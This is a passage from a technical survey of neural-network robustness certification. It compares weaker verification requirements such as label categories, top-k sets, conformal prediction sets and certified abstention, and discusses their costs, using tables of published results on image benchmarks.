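Abstract coherence implies coherence, because the candidate set contains all the real answers and a larger set never has a smaller category. The converse fails when the bounds are too loose. In the threshold example with t = 0.7, the network always gives label 2, so it is coherent. Intervals return {1, 2}, which is every label, so abstract coherence fails. (Marzari and colleagues' own example is less clear. It checks coherence only where two inputs are equal, but abstract coherence on a whole square, where the network really does give an unacceptable label.)

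In their five-label network, suppose labels 2, 3 and 5 are safe, label 1 is tolerable and label 4 is neither. The larger region's candidate set, {1, 2, 3, 5}, fits only a wider category that includes label 1 as well as the safe labels. A search of this region found a small part where the network does assign label 1, so even a perfect verifier would have left label 1 in the set. Tighter bounds cannot make a region acceptable when the network assigns both safe and tolerable labels within it, but a wider category can.

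### Animals and vehicles

Marzari and colleagues tested the idea on 50 CIFAR-10 cases, using α,β-CROWN with a 100-second limit. They compared exact labels with four categories (mammals, other animals, land vehicles and other vehicles) and with two (animals and vehicles).

| Radius | Level | Exact label proved | Only category proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | exact label | 46 | – | 4 | 0 |
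| 1/255 | four groups | 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/255 | animal or vehicle | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2/255 | exact label | 27 | – | 11 | 12 |
| 2/255 | four groups | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 2/255 | animal or vehicle | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

At radius 2/255, the share of accepted cases rises from 54% to 90%, partly because the verifier finishes more often and partly because the requirement is weaker.

No case timed out at 1/255, so the results there isolate the effect of the weaker requirement. The verifier had found counterexamples for four images, and all four pass at the coarser level. The network still changes its answer on these images, but the changes stay within a category.

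At 2/255, Marzari and colleagues give only totals. The coarser level leaves 5 cases unaccepted, so it must accept at least 6 of the 11 images with known counterexamples, where the network demonstrably changes its label. The 18 new acceptances therefore consist of 6 to 11 of these images and 7 to 12 that had timed out.

The verifier had an easier property to prove for the images that had previously timed out. Proving that the label is always "cat" takes nine positive margins, but four positive margins for "cat" over the vehicles are enough to prove that the label is always an animal, because they show that no vehicle wins. The category proof doesn't show whether the network also keeps the same label for these images.

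### Objections to the hierarchy

The analyst chooses the categories, so the result depends on the analyst's judgement. Marzari and colleagues reply that verification always relies on such judgements, which experts base on knowledge of the application. This is fair, since choosing a radius is also a judgement, but a mistake in the hierarchy can turn a failure into a pass. Their hierarchy places "horse" among both the land vehicles and the mammals, so confusing a horse with a truck counts as staying within a category. The experiment therefore doesn't fully support their conclusion that the network reliably separates animals from vehicles at 1/255. An analyst could also make almost any failure pass by drawing the categories after seeing the candidate sets, so it is safer to fix them in advance.

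A category can also be too coarse to be useful. In the five-label network, the wider category excludes only label 4. The category "animal" does not help someone who needs to tell cats from dogs. Reporting the finest level that the verifier can prove reduces this problem, because the coarser levels then add information without hiding a failure to prove the exact label.

Marzari and colleagues use several levels in this way to rank attacks on a simulated robot that follows a person. When the person walks towards it, the robot should back away quickly and hardly turn. A more tolerant level allows any amount of turning. The robot stayed within the tolerant level when the attack brightened a patch of the camera image or added small noise, but not when it blacked out random pixels in a patch. An ordinary check would have reported failure for all three attacks. In a second situation, the robot met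 both levels under the brightening attack but only the tolerant one under the other two. Each attack has only one result per situation, so the experiment demonstrates the method but doesn't establish which attack is generally worse.

The CIFAR-10 sample is also small, at 50 cases. If it were random, the 95% confidence interval for the accepted share at 2/255 would be about 39% to 68% with exact labels and about 78% to 97% with the coarser categories. The improvement is too large to be chance, but its size depends heavily on the network, the images and the hierarchy.

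Accepting categories also doesn't make exact verification easier in the worst case, because checking a single label is a special case of checking a category. Marzari and colleagues describe their problem as NP-complete, but their definition uses the candidate set from a given abstract domain, and for intervals a verifier can compute that set in polynomial time. The problem becomes hard when the set doesn't fit into a category and the verifier has to determine whether the network can actually output a label outside that category.

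### Top-k and affinity robustness

We can take the categories from the network's own ranking of labels instead of fixing them in advance. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) studies this option partly because some images fit several labels. A satellite image of a highway crossing a river has only one official label in the paper's data, although either "highway" or "river" would describe it.

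A network is top-k robust at an input if the same k labels have the k highest scores throughout the region, in any order. A network can be locally robust but not top-2 robust, because the labels in second and third place can swap while the same label stays first. Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-K robustness, which requires the network to be top-k robust for at least one k from 1 to K. Affinity robustness also requires those k labels to all belong to one of several sets that the analyst allows.

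Leino and Fredrikson's formula for relaxed top-K robustness is weaker than this description, because it lets k vary between perturbed inputs. Suppose the original ranking is 1, 2, 3, and two perturbed inputs have the rankings 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3. The first has the same top label as the original, and the second has the same top two labels in a different order. The formula therefore holds for K = 2, although neither the top label nor the set of top two labels is the same for all three inputs. It still guarantees that the top label is 1 or 2. Their certification method proves the stronger version, in which k is the same throughout the region.

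With the same k throughout, these definitions are stricter than requiring a tolerable candidate set, because every label in the top k must outrank every label outside it. Suppose the scores lie in [3, 10] for "cat", [1, 8] for "dog" and [2, 2.5] for "car". "Car" always scores below "cat", so the candidate set is {cat, dog}. But the bounds allow "dog" to score above "cat" or below "car", so they prove neither top-1 nor top-2 robustness.

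Leino and Fredrikson trained networks for each requirement and certified them at a Euclidean radius of 0.141 by bounding how quickly the difference between two scores can change. EuroSAT contains satellite images in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses of five.

| Images | Requirement | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | one label | 86.2% | 74.9% | 20.4% |
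| EuroSAT | may add highway and river | 91.7% | 79.8% | 17.0% |
| EuroSAT | may also group two crop classes | 93.0% | 81.9% | 15.1% |
| EuroSAT | relaxed top-3 | 98.7% | 90.8% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | one label | 47.3% | 28.1% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | within a superclass | 52.0% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | relaxed top-5 | 70.6% | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| TinyImageNet | one label | 34.6% | 22.4% | 63.9% |
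| TinyImageNet | relaxed top-5 | 53.7% | 27.7% | 44.7% |

The definition of a correct answer changes from row to row. With relaxed top-5, an image counts towards certified accuracy if the true label is in the certified set, which may contain five labels. Much of the increase therefore comes from easier scoring. On EuroSAT, allowing a few plausible confusions gains 7 points, compared with 16 for relaxed top-3, but limits the acceptable errors much more tightly.

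Some of the gain reflects real overlap between classes. The standard network was not certified on 39% of the highway images, and the relaxed top-3 network was certified on 72% of those. Many of the certified sets grouped "highway" with crops when the road ran through fields, or with residential buildings when it ran near houses.

Training for the weaker requirement may also help with the original one. On CIFAR-100, the relaxed top-5 network had a top-1 certificate for 5% of the images that the standard network couldn't certify. This figure includes only the gains, and the relaxed network may have lost top-1 certificates on other images.

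### When a weaker requirement takes longer to check

A weaker requirement can cause more timeouts. Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, add layers to a network that encode a complicated requirement as a condition on one output, so that existing verifiers can check it. They used this method with α,β-CROWN on 305 CIFAR-10 cases:

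| Requirement | Proved | Counterexample | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label | 72.13% | 14.43% | 13.44% |
| Same top two labels | 45.20% | 13.48% | 41.32% |
| Relaxed top-2 | 51.48% | 9.18% | 39.34% |
| Affinity | 53.11% | 9.51% | 37.38% |

Any case that keeps the same label also meets the relaxed top-2 and affinity requirements, so at least 72.13% of the cases meet both. The verifier proved far fewer. Afzal and colleagues suggest that the requirements' nested "and" and "or" conditions make the search harder. Checking for a single label first, and trying the weaker requirement only if that fails, would keep all the original proofs. On the smaller MNIST networks, timeouts fell from 10% to 7.78% for relaxed top-2 and to 3.33% for affinity.

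Marzari and colleagues' categories have a simpler logical form. A counterexample is an input at which one label outside the category scores at least as high as every label inside it. The standard format for verification problems can express this without extra layers. That may be why the number of their timeouts fell on CIFAR-10, although the two experiments also used different cases.

### Ignoring uncertain errors

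Another option is to tolerate a wrong label if the network gives it with low confidence. Afzal and colleagues measure confidence by the label's softmax probability and define three requirements:

- **Relaxed robustness** allows another label to win only if its confidence stays below a threshold, such as 80%.
- **Strong robustness** applies if the network is confident enough on the original image. The label must then stay the same and its confidence must remain above a second threshold.
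- **Smoothness** limits how much the confidence in the original label may change in either direction.

Only relaxed robustness weakens the usual requirement. To avoid exponentials, the method replaces confidence with the gap between the two highest scores. If this gap is below log 4, or about 1.39, the top label's confidence must be below 80%, so a proof is valid. A counterexample, however, may be an error that the requirement was meant to allow, because with ten labels a gap of 1.39 is compatible with a confidence of only 31%.

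Relaxed robustness helps only if the system treats uncertain answers differently, because otherwise it will still act on the wrong label. It also does little for a network that gives wrong answers with high confidence. On 45 traffic-sign cases, Afzal and colleagues found 42 counterexamples and no proofs at every threshold they tried, up to 98%. One network classified an 80 km/h sign as 120 km/h with 99.99% confidence after a change of at most 5/255. A category of speed-limit signs would accept this dangerous error, so labels that look alike or have related meanings aren't necessarily safe to group together.

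### Sets that contain the true label

In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) construct sets that contain the true label with a chosen probability. They combine a verifier with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples held back from training. The earlier guarantees concern the labels that the network gives, which may all be wrong.

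For a 90% guarantee with 99 held-back images, we give each image an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network assigns to the true label. We take the 90th smallest score as the threshold q. The prediction set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q, which is 0.3 if q is 0.7. The set contains the true label with a probability of at least 90% if the new image and the held-back ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

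An attack can break this 90% guarantee by pushing the true label's probability below 0.3. Jeary and colleagues therefore use the verifier to compute an upper bound on each label's probability over the region around the received image, and they keep every label whose bound is at least 0.3. The unaltered image lies in that region, so each label's bound is at least as high as its probability on the unaltered image. The new set contains every label the ordinary set would have contained without the attack, so the guarantee still holds.

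In another version, the verifier runs only on the held-back images. It computes the worst error score near each one, and using these scores raises the threshold q. New images then need no verification, but the threshold has to be recomputed if the radius changes.

With either version, loose bounds can make the sets larger but can't invalidate the guarantee. The table gives results under attack for the version that verifies each new image, with a target of 90%. The Euclidean radius is 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for the others.

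| Images | Ordinary sets: contain true label | Average size | Verified sets: contain true label | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 labels) | 87.8% | 1.7 | 98.6% | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 labels) | 89.0% | 6.7 | 97.1% | 22.5 |
| TinyImageNet (200 labels) | 88.6% | 38.2 | 95.8% | 72.5 |

The attack pushed the ordinary sets' coverage only one or two points below the target. The verified sets exceed the target by 6 to 9 points, but they are about two to three times as large. They are larger than this attack requires, although a stronger attack might make more of the extra labels necessary. Jeary and colleagues acknowledge that for large networks, incomplete verifiers would give bounds too loose to be useful.

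*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with networks that limit how quickly their scores can change. The paper also stresses that the conformal guarantee is an average over inputs. A method could include the true label for 99% of easy images and only 60% of hard ones and still reach 90% overall. A candidate set, by contrast, has a guarantee for each region, but that guarantee concerns only the network's behaviour.

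### Choosing an action with overlapping bounds

A system that has to act can also use the bounds without reducing them to one label. CARRL, developed by Björn Lütjens, Michael Everett and Jonathan How, does this for reinforcement learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each possible action. Normally, the system takes the action with the highest estimate. If noise or an attacker may have altered the observation, CARRL instead computes a lower bound on each estimate over all possible true observations and takes the action with the highest lower bound.

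If the estimate for braking lies in [4, 6] and the estimate for driving on lies in [2, 10], the intervals overlap, so the verifier can't determine which action has the higher estimate. CARRL brakes because the estimate for braking is at least 4 whatever the true observation is, while the estimate for driving on could be as low as 2.

CARRL guarantees a minimum estimate for the chosen action if the true observation lies in the assumed region. It doesn't guarantee that the action is the best one, since driving on might have been worth 10. The bound covers only the network's estimate, so the real reward can be lower if the network has learned the values badly. A larger assumed region can lower the bounds but not raise them, which may make the system too cautious.

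The same rule has no comparable meaning for an ordinary classifier, because a label's score doesn't measure how good it would be to act on that label. In the road-sign example, the lower bound for "yield" is higher, 2 against 1, but stopping is the safer response. Choosing to stop requires knowing how harmful each mistake would be, which the scores don't measure.

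## Refusing to answer when certification fails

If no category of labels is safe enough to act on, the deployed system can abstain whenever the verifier fails to certify an input. It then passes the input to a fallback, such as a person or a simpler program.

Lorenz and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a verifier. In offline certification, developers run it on test inputs before deployment and report the share it certifies. In online certification, the deployed system runs it on every input it receives. The offline share predicts later performance only if later inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs. An online certificate doesn't depend on this assumption, because it applies to the specific input the system has received.

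The true label of a live input is unknown, so the system accepts every answer that the verifier proves stable, right or wrong. The refusal rate is therefore 100% minus the percentage of answers proved stable, not 100% minus the certified accuracy. Live checks also have to be fast. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) rule out complete verification for real-time use on networks of interesting size, so a live system usually needs a faster, incomplete check.

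### What a live certificate proves

Suppose noise or an attacker changes an input x₀ into x, which is at most ε away, and the system receives only x. If the verifier certifies x at radius ε, the network gives the same label to every input within ε of x, including x₀. The system can therefore return the label it would have given x₀.

Such a certificate shows only that no change of up to ε affected the label. Lorenz and colleagues describe it as a guarantee that nobody manipulated the input, which is too strong because x may well differ from x₀.

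The argument relies on distance being the same in both directions. Some perturbations work in only one direction. In the lighting model of Gehr and colleagues, for example, bright pixels can only get brighter. A live check for such perturbations has to cover the darker images that could have produced the received one, not the brighter images it could become.

A certified label can still be wrong, as with any proof of local robustness. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified 83.65% of the test images in Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, at a Euclidean radius of 0.25. Of the test images, 79.54% were both certified and correctly classified, so almost 5% of the certified answers were wrong.

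A certificate also doesn't show that the input resembles the training data. *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (Franco, 2024) finds that the number of certified inputs is closely related to accuracy on familiar data, but a verifier can certify inputs from a different distribution too.

### When an attacker can force a refusal

An attacker who changes an input by at most ε can't make the system return a label different from the original input's, but may be able to make it refuse. In the threshold example with t = 0.3, the network gives label 1 for z between 0.3 and 0.7 and label 2 elsewhere. With a live radius of 0.05, interval propagation certifies z below 0.25, between 0.35 and 0.55, and above 0.85. An attacker can therefore move z from 0.52 to 0.56, where the system refuses, even though the network gives label 1 to every point within 0.05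 of 0.56.

Some original inputs are safe from this. Suppose that:

1. the verifier certifies x₀ at radius 2ε, and
2. its bounds never get looser when the region shrinks.

If x₀ is certified at radius 2ε, then any x within ε of x₀ is certified at radius ε. Any input within ε of x is at most 2ε from x₀, so the region around x lies inside the region around x₀. The bounds computed for the smaller region are at least as tight as those for the larger one, so they prove the same label.

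In the example, intervals certify z at radius 0.1 only if z is below 0.2, so the argument applies only to those inputs. Inputs between 0.4 and 0.5 or above 0.9 are also safe, because every point within 0.05 of them is certified at the live radius. The two conditions are therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary.

Certifying inputs at twice the radius can be much harder. In the MNIST results from Lorenz and colleagues, doubling the radius from 0.02 to 0.04 cost most of the certificates with ordinary training, but very few with certified training. (These results come from separate networks and from linear bounds, so they only suggest how many inputs the argument would protect.)

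Intervals meet the second condition. If each input to a layer is given a new interval inside its old one, the new bounds on each weighted sum lie inside the old bounds. ReLU preserves this nesting because it never decreases as its input grows. The same reasoning applies at every layer, so the nesting holds up to the final margins.

DeepPoly's slope rule (Singh et al.) can give a looser lower bound for a smaller input range, because shrinking the range can make the rule switch its lower line for a ReLU from y = 0 to y = x. For an input in [−1, 1], the lower bound on the ReLU's output is 0, but for [−0.9, 1] it is −0.9.

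An attacker can exploit this even if the network never changes its answer. Suppose the two scores are ReLU(z) and −0.3, so label 1 always has the higher score. If the original input is at z = 0 and the live radius is 0.5, DeepPoly certifies label 1 at twice that radius, because its lower bound on ReLU(z) over [−1, 1] is 0. If the attacker moves the input to z = 0.1, the live region becomes [−0.4, 0.6] and the lower bound drops to −0.4. This is below −0.3, so the system refuses to answer.

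A verifier can run intervals alongside DeepPoly and accept the input if either method certifies it, which protects every original that intervals certify at 2ε. It can also keep the whole triangle for each ReLU, since the triangle for a smaller range lies inside the triangle for a larger one. In theory, an exact verifier that certifies a region also certifies every smaller region inside it, but with a time limit it may finish on the large region and run out of time on a smaller one.

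### Networks with a built-in refusal

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certification check into the network. Their GloRo networks have one extra output for "refuse". The network computes this output's score from the other scores and a limit on how quickly they can change with the input, rather than learning it separately as it would for an abstain class.

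Let Kᵢ be an upper bound on how much label i's score can change per unit of distance between inputs, known as a Lipschitz bound. If label j has the highest score at x, the extra score is

max over i ≠ j of Nᵢ(x) + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε.

Within distance ε of the input, label i's score can rise by at most Kᵢε and label j's can fall by at most Kⱼε. If label j's score still exceeds the extra score, no other label can overtake it, so the network returns j; otherwise, it refuses to answer.

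The 2ε argument also applies to this check. Changing the input by up to ε can reduce label j's lead over label i by at most (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε. If the lead at the original input is more than 2(Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε, then more than (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)ε remains after the change, which is enough to pass the check.

Leino and colleagues also prove a property they call global robustness. If the network checks each input at radius ε/2, any two inputs that it accepts with different labels are more than ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε/2 of both and would need two labels. Checking at half the radius therefore stops an attacker who can move an input by up to ε from changing one accepted label to another. But if the network refuses the original input, it may still accept the altered one with a label different from the one it would have given the original without the option to refuse. Checking at the full radius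 ε prevents this too.

The bound Kᵢ comes from multiplying limits for the separate layers. The developers can compute it once after training, so checking a new input takes almost no extra time. But the product can be much too large. For label 1 in the threshold example, the layers give √2 × √5, or about 3.16, while the true limit is 1. The table compares three live checks at radius 0.05 with t = 0.3.

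| Check | Refused values of z | Share of [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.25 to 0.35, 0.65 to 0.75 | 10% |
| Intervals | 0.25 to 0.35, 0.55 to 0.85 | 20% |
| Lipschitz bound from the layers | 0.14 to 0.46, 0.54 to 0.86 | 32% |

Even the exact check must refuse 10% of the inputs, because the network really does assign both labels within their regions. Any network that uses more than one label has to refuse inputs near the boundaries between labels.

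Training can reduce the excess refusals. Leino and colleagues treat "refuse" as a label that is never correct, so the usual training loss penalises both wrong answers and refusals. On CIFAR-10, this brought the Lipschitz bound down to about 16, compared with more than 10 million for a network with standard training. Their results in 2021 were:

| Images and Euclidean radius | Accuracy without refusals | Certified accuracy |
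|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% |

With refusals switched on, the CIFAR-10 network correctly labels 58.4% of the unaltered test images. For each of the others, it either refuses to answer or gives a certified but wrong label. Certifying the whole test set took 0.4 seconds. Leino and Fredrikson's relaxed top-K networks use the same extra output but refuse only if they can't certify any of the permitted sets of top labels.

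### Later Lipschitz certifiers

Tobler and colleagues found errors in the original GloRo code. For networks with very small weights, the code could compute Lipschitz bounds that were far too low. On a network they altered to trigger this error, it reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% on MNIST at radius 1.58, but attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images that it had certified. The code also certified any output in which all the scores were equal, although such an output does not favor any label.

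The design itself also had a weakness, because it estimates each layer's limit with a method that approaches the true value from below, and stopping early gives a number too small to be a sound bound. Tobler and colleagues use a method that approaches from above, and they checked their program with the verification tool Dafny. The program takes about 8 milliseconds per answer. On an MNIST network at radius 0.3, it certified 95.74% of the test images, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code.

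The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes with real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* gives counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier that relies on this assumption. Someone who controls the weights can make the certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images. The paper's method accounts for rounding in the deployed network and remains fast.

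Other work extends the approach to larger or existing networks. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) train Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters and report certified accuracy gains of up to 8% on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 1. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) uses Lipschitz margins to detect altered inputs to pre-trained classifiers. Transformers remain difficult because a standard attention layer has no finite Lipschitz bound. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

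### What refusals cost

Refusing to answer is useful only if the system has a sensible fallback. Lorenz and colleagues divide fallbacks into two groups. Some always give an answer but may perform worse, such as a simpler network, hand-written rules or a fixed response. Others preserve the quality of the answers but take longer or stop the service, such as running a more precise verifier, asking a human reviewer, or stopping a car that can't identify an obstacle.

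They describe the first kind of cost with the formula

u_total = (1 − a)u_model + a·u_fallback,

where a is the refusal rate and u is average usefulness, for example accuracy. For the second kind, the average cost per input is

c_total = c_model + a·c_fallback.

The system runs the network and the verifier before it knows whether it needs the fallback, so c_model always applies and here must include the live check.

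We can apply both formulas to the earlier invented example, in which the network classifies 950 of 1,000 unaltered inputs correctly. The verifier proves 730 answers stable, including 700 correct ones, so a is 0.27 and u_model is 700/730, or about 95.9%. Without refusals, the network's accuracy is 95%. A human reviewer who gets 99% of the refused inputs right raises the system's accuracy to 96.7%, while a simple program that gets 80% right lowers it to 91.6%.

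The break-even point is 92.6%, because the network would have been right on 250 of the 270 refused inputs. The values of u must come from the inputs that each part handles, since a fallback's accuracy on the whole test set could be misleading if the refused inputs are harder than average. This calculation leaves out the benefit of refusing when someone has altered the inputs.

Suppose the network and verifier take 0.01 seconds per input and the reviewer takes 5 seconds per refused input. At a refusal rate of 27%, the average time is 0.01 + 0.27 × 5 = 1.36 seconds per input. At 90%, the average is 4.51 seconds, and the reviewer needs 75 minutes for every 1,000 inputs instead of about 23.

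A rise in refusals can disable a system without changing any of its certified answers. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that sends uncertified malware scans to human reviewers, whose overload could delay new apps and updates. They also show that tampering with a network's training can greatly raise its refusal rate.

### Passing the input to another network

Trying a more precise verifier on the same network is safe, because every verifier proves a property of that network. Switching to a second certified network is not always safe. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) study systems that try several networks in a fixed order and return the first certified answer. They prove that the combined system's certificate may be false even if each network's own certificate is sound.

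Their counterexample needs only two networks. At an input x, the verifier can't certify network A but certifies network B with the label "cat", so the system returns "cat". At a nearby input x′, it certifies network A with the label "dog", so the system returns "dog". Network B's certificate still holds, because B also labels x′ "cat". But the system uses A at x′, so its answer changes within the supposedly certified region.

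The choice of network therefore needs a certificate too. ACE, presented by Mueller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, meets this requirement. It combines a network with good certified accuracy, a more accurate network without certificates, and a selector S that outputs 1 or 0:

answer = S(x) × certified network's answer + (1 − S(x)) × accurate network's answer.

The selector predicts whether an input will be easy to certify. It can be a separate classifier or a rule that picks the certified network when that network's probabilities are concentrated on a few labels. The combined system has a certificate only if the verifier proves that the selector's choice and the certified network's label both stay the same throughout the region. If the verifier proved only that the label stays the same, an attacker could still switch the input to the other network.

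ACE always answers, but its fallback answers come without a guarantee. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, it reached 90.1% ordinary accuracy and 27.5% certified accuracy. The best retuned networks with certified training, described earlier, reach about 64.5% certified accuracy but only about 80% ordinary accuracy.

A system can also certify its whole procedure, including the fallbacks. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) does this for systems that act over several steps. The method fixes the order of the fallbacks in advance, records which one the system uses, and abstains and stops the run if no fallback is acceptable.

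### Abstention in randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing abstains for a different reason: too few samples to be confident of the answer. It builds a new classifier by adding random noise to many copies of the input, running the original network on each, and returning the most common label. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Accurate*, give the certified Euclidean radius as

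R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the leading label's share of the votes, and p_B is an upper bound on any other label's share. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve.

Computing the true shares would require infinitely many noisy copies, so the system estimates them from a sample and allows a small error probability α. If the sample doesn't establish a winner with confidence 1 − α, the system abstains. Suppose α is 0.001 and all nine of nine copies get the label "cat". If the true share of "cat" were one half, it would win all nine votes with probability 1/512, or about 0.002. This is above α, so the system can't conclude that "cat" has a majority. A tenth vote for "cat" would lower the probability to 1/1024, just below α, which would be enough.

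More samples can also enlarge the radius. With σ = 0.5 and unanimous votes, 100 copies give a radius of about 0.75 and 10,000 copies give about 1.60. Extra sampling can't remove every abstention, since the votes may be almost evenly split. In *Robust Privacy*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use smoothing certificates to limit what a released answer reveals about its input. They find that more samples improve both privacy and accuracy but require more computation for each answer.

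Unlike the guarantee from bound propagation, this one applies to the smoothed classifier rather than the original network, and it can be wrong with probability up to α. Because the noise is random, the system may answer an input once and abstain on the same input later. The 2ε argument only partly applies. If a correct certificate covers radius 2ε around the original, the smoothed classifier's label stays the same at every input within ε, but a new noise sample may be too inconclusive to prove it.

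Sampling is also slow. In the comparison by Leino and colleagues, smoothing took about 36,800 seconds to certify the CIFAR-10 test set, or almost four seconds per image.

Horváth and colleagues combine smoothing with ACE in a system called ACES. It uses the smoothed classifier if the selector chooses it with enough confidence, and a more accurate ordinary network if the selector confidently chooses that one. If neither choice is certain, the system returns the label on which both networks agree, or abstains if they disagree. Raising the selector's threshold sends more images to the smoothed classifier. On ImageNet, this gives the following results:

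| Threshold | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 28.2% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 39.2% |
| 1.0 | 57.2% | 42.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 lowers ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and raises certified accuracy by 28.2 points. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowers ordinary accuracy by another 11.6 points but raises certified accuracy by only 3 points.

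## Classifiers trained with an abstain class

A network can also learn when to abstain. It has one extra output, the abstain score, and abstains whenever that score is the highest. Training targets a weaker requirement than local robustness, under which the network should label an unperturbed input correctly but may return either that label or "abstain" for any other input in the perturbation region.

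GloRo networks refuse whenever a proof fails, so looser bounds cause more refusals. In a network trained with an abstain class, the abstain score has its own trained weights, so loose bounds affect only what a verifier can prove about the network, not when it abstains. The verifier has to bound the abstain score over the region like any other score. Developers certify the network on test inputs with known labels. Once deployed, it needs no verifier and decides whether to abstain from a single ordinary run.

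### The condition to verify

Let y be the correct label and Nₐ the abstain score. A perturbed input can receive a wrong label k only if k scores at least as high as both y and "abstain". The verifier therefore has to prove, for every wrong label k, that

max(N_y(x′), Nₐ(x′)) − Nₖ(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the region.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami et al., 2023) allows this difference to be 0, so ties count as successes.

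Bounding the two margins separately can be too strict, because the correct label may beat k in one part of the region and "abstain" may beat it in the rest. Take the threshold example with t = 0.3, and suppose that the unperturbed input is z = 0, its correct label is 2 and the region is [−1, 1]. Without an abstain class, the ambiguity is real, because label 1 wins between 0.3 and 0.7. Now add the abstain score

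Nₐ(z) = 2 ReLU(z) − 0.1.

The network gives label 2 for z below 0.2 and abstains above 0.2, so it never returns label 1. The higher-scoring of label 2 and "abstain" always scores at least 0.1 above label 1. But neither beats label 1 everywhere, since label 2 scores below it for z between 0.3 and 0.7, and "abstain" scores below it for z less than 0.1.

### Replacing the maximum with a weighted average

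The maximum is awkward for a verifier that works with linear functions. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, extended interval propagation to this problem. Their bound uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least as large as any weighted average of them. For any weight λ between 0 and 1, it is therefore enough to prove that

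λN_y + (1 − λ)Nₐ − Nₖ > 0

throughout the region. This is a single margin, so the verifier can merge it with the last layer as usual. In the example, with h₁ = ReLU(z) and h₂ = ReLU(z − 0.5), it becomes

0.4λ − 0.1 + (1 − 2λ)h₁ + 2h₂.

Intervals give h₁ in [0, 1] and h₂ in [0, 0.5], which leads to these lower bounds:

| Weight λ on label 2 | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 0 (only "abstain") | −0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0 |
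| 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 | −0.3 |
| 1 (only label 2) | −0.7 |

With λ = 0.5, the h₁ terms cancel and the bound equals the true minimum, 0.1. Interval propagation therefore certifies the whole region without splitting.

The lower bound is a concave, piecewise linear function of λ, so the best weight is at a breakpoint or an endpoint. Breakpoints occur only where the coefficient of a hidden value changes sign, and each coefficient changes sign at most once. For n values in the last hidden layer, the verifier sorts at most n breakpoints and compares the bounds there and at the endpoints. It does this separately for each wrong label.

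The weighted average can still miss a true property. Suppose a region contains two inputs. At the first, label y leads label k by 1 and "abstain" trails k by 2. At the second, "abstain" leads k by 1 and y trails k by 2. The network never returns k, but a proof would need a single λ that is above 2/3 for the first input and below 1/3 for the second. Splitting the region solves this problem. With interval bounds, averaging loses no further precision, because the box around the last hidden layer is convex and the best weight therefore gives the same result as the maximum.

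### Several abstain classes

A single abstain class may not be flexible enough. Baharlouei and colleagues show this with an example in which each input is one number. Real data cluster around 0, altered data cluster around −10 and 10, and two thirds of all inputs are altered. A network with no hidden layers and one abstain class can draw only one boundary. A boundary at 5 misses the altered inputs around −10, so the error rate is about 34%, slightly worse than the 33.3% from abstaining on every input. With two abstain classes, the network can draw boundaries at −5 and 5, which cuts the error rate to about 0.5%.

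An extra layer could combine several abstain scores into one by taking their maximum, but extra layers loosen interval bounds. In a test with 400 points, interval analysis failed to verify 13 for a network with two abstain classes and 21 for one with an extra layer and a single abstain class.

The verifier now has to prove that the highest score among the correct label and all the abstain classes exceeds the score of k. It uses one weight for each of them, all non-negative and adding up to 1. Sorting finds the best weight only when there is a single abstain class. For several, the verifier repeatedly finds the worst point in the box for the current weights and shifts weight towards the classes that score well there. As with α-CROWN's slopes, it can stop at any time. (The printed algorithm starts with all the weight on the correct label and then only multiplies and rescales the weights. Those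 that start at 0 stay there, so in practice the search needs positive starting weights.)

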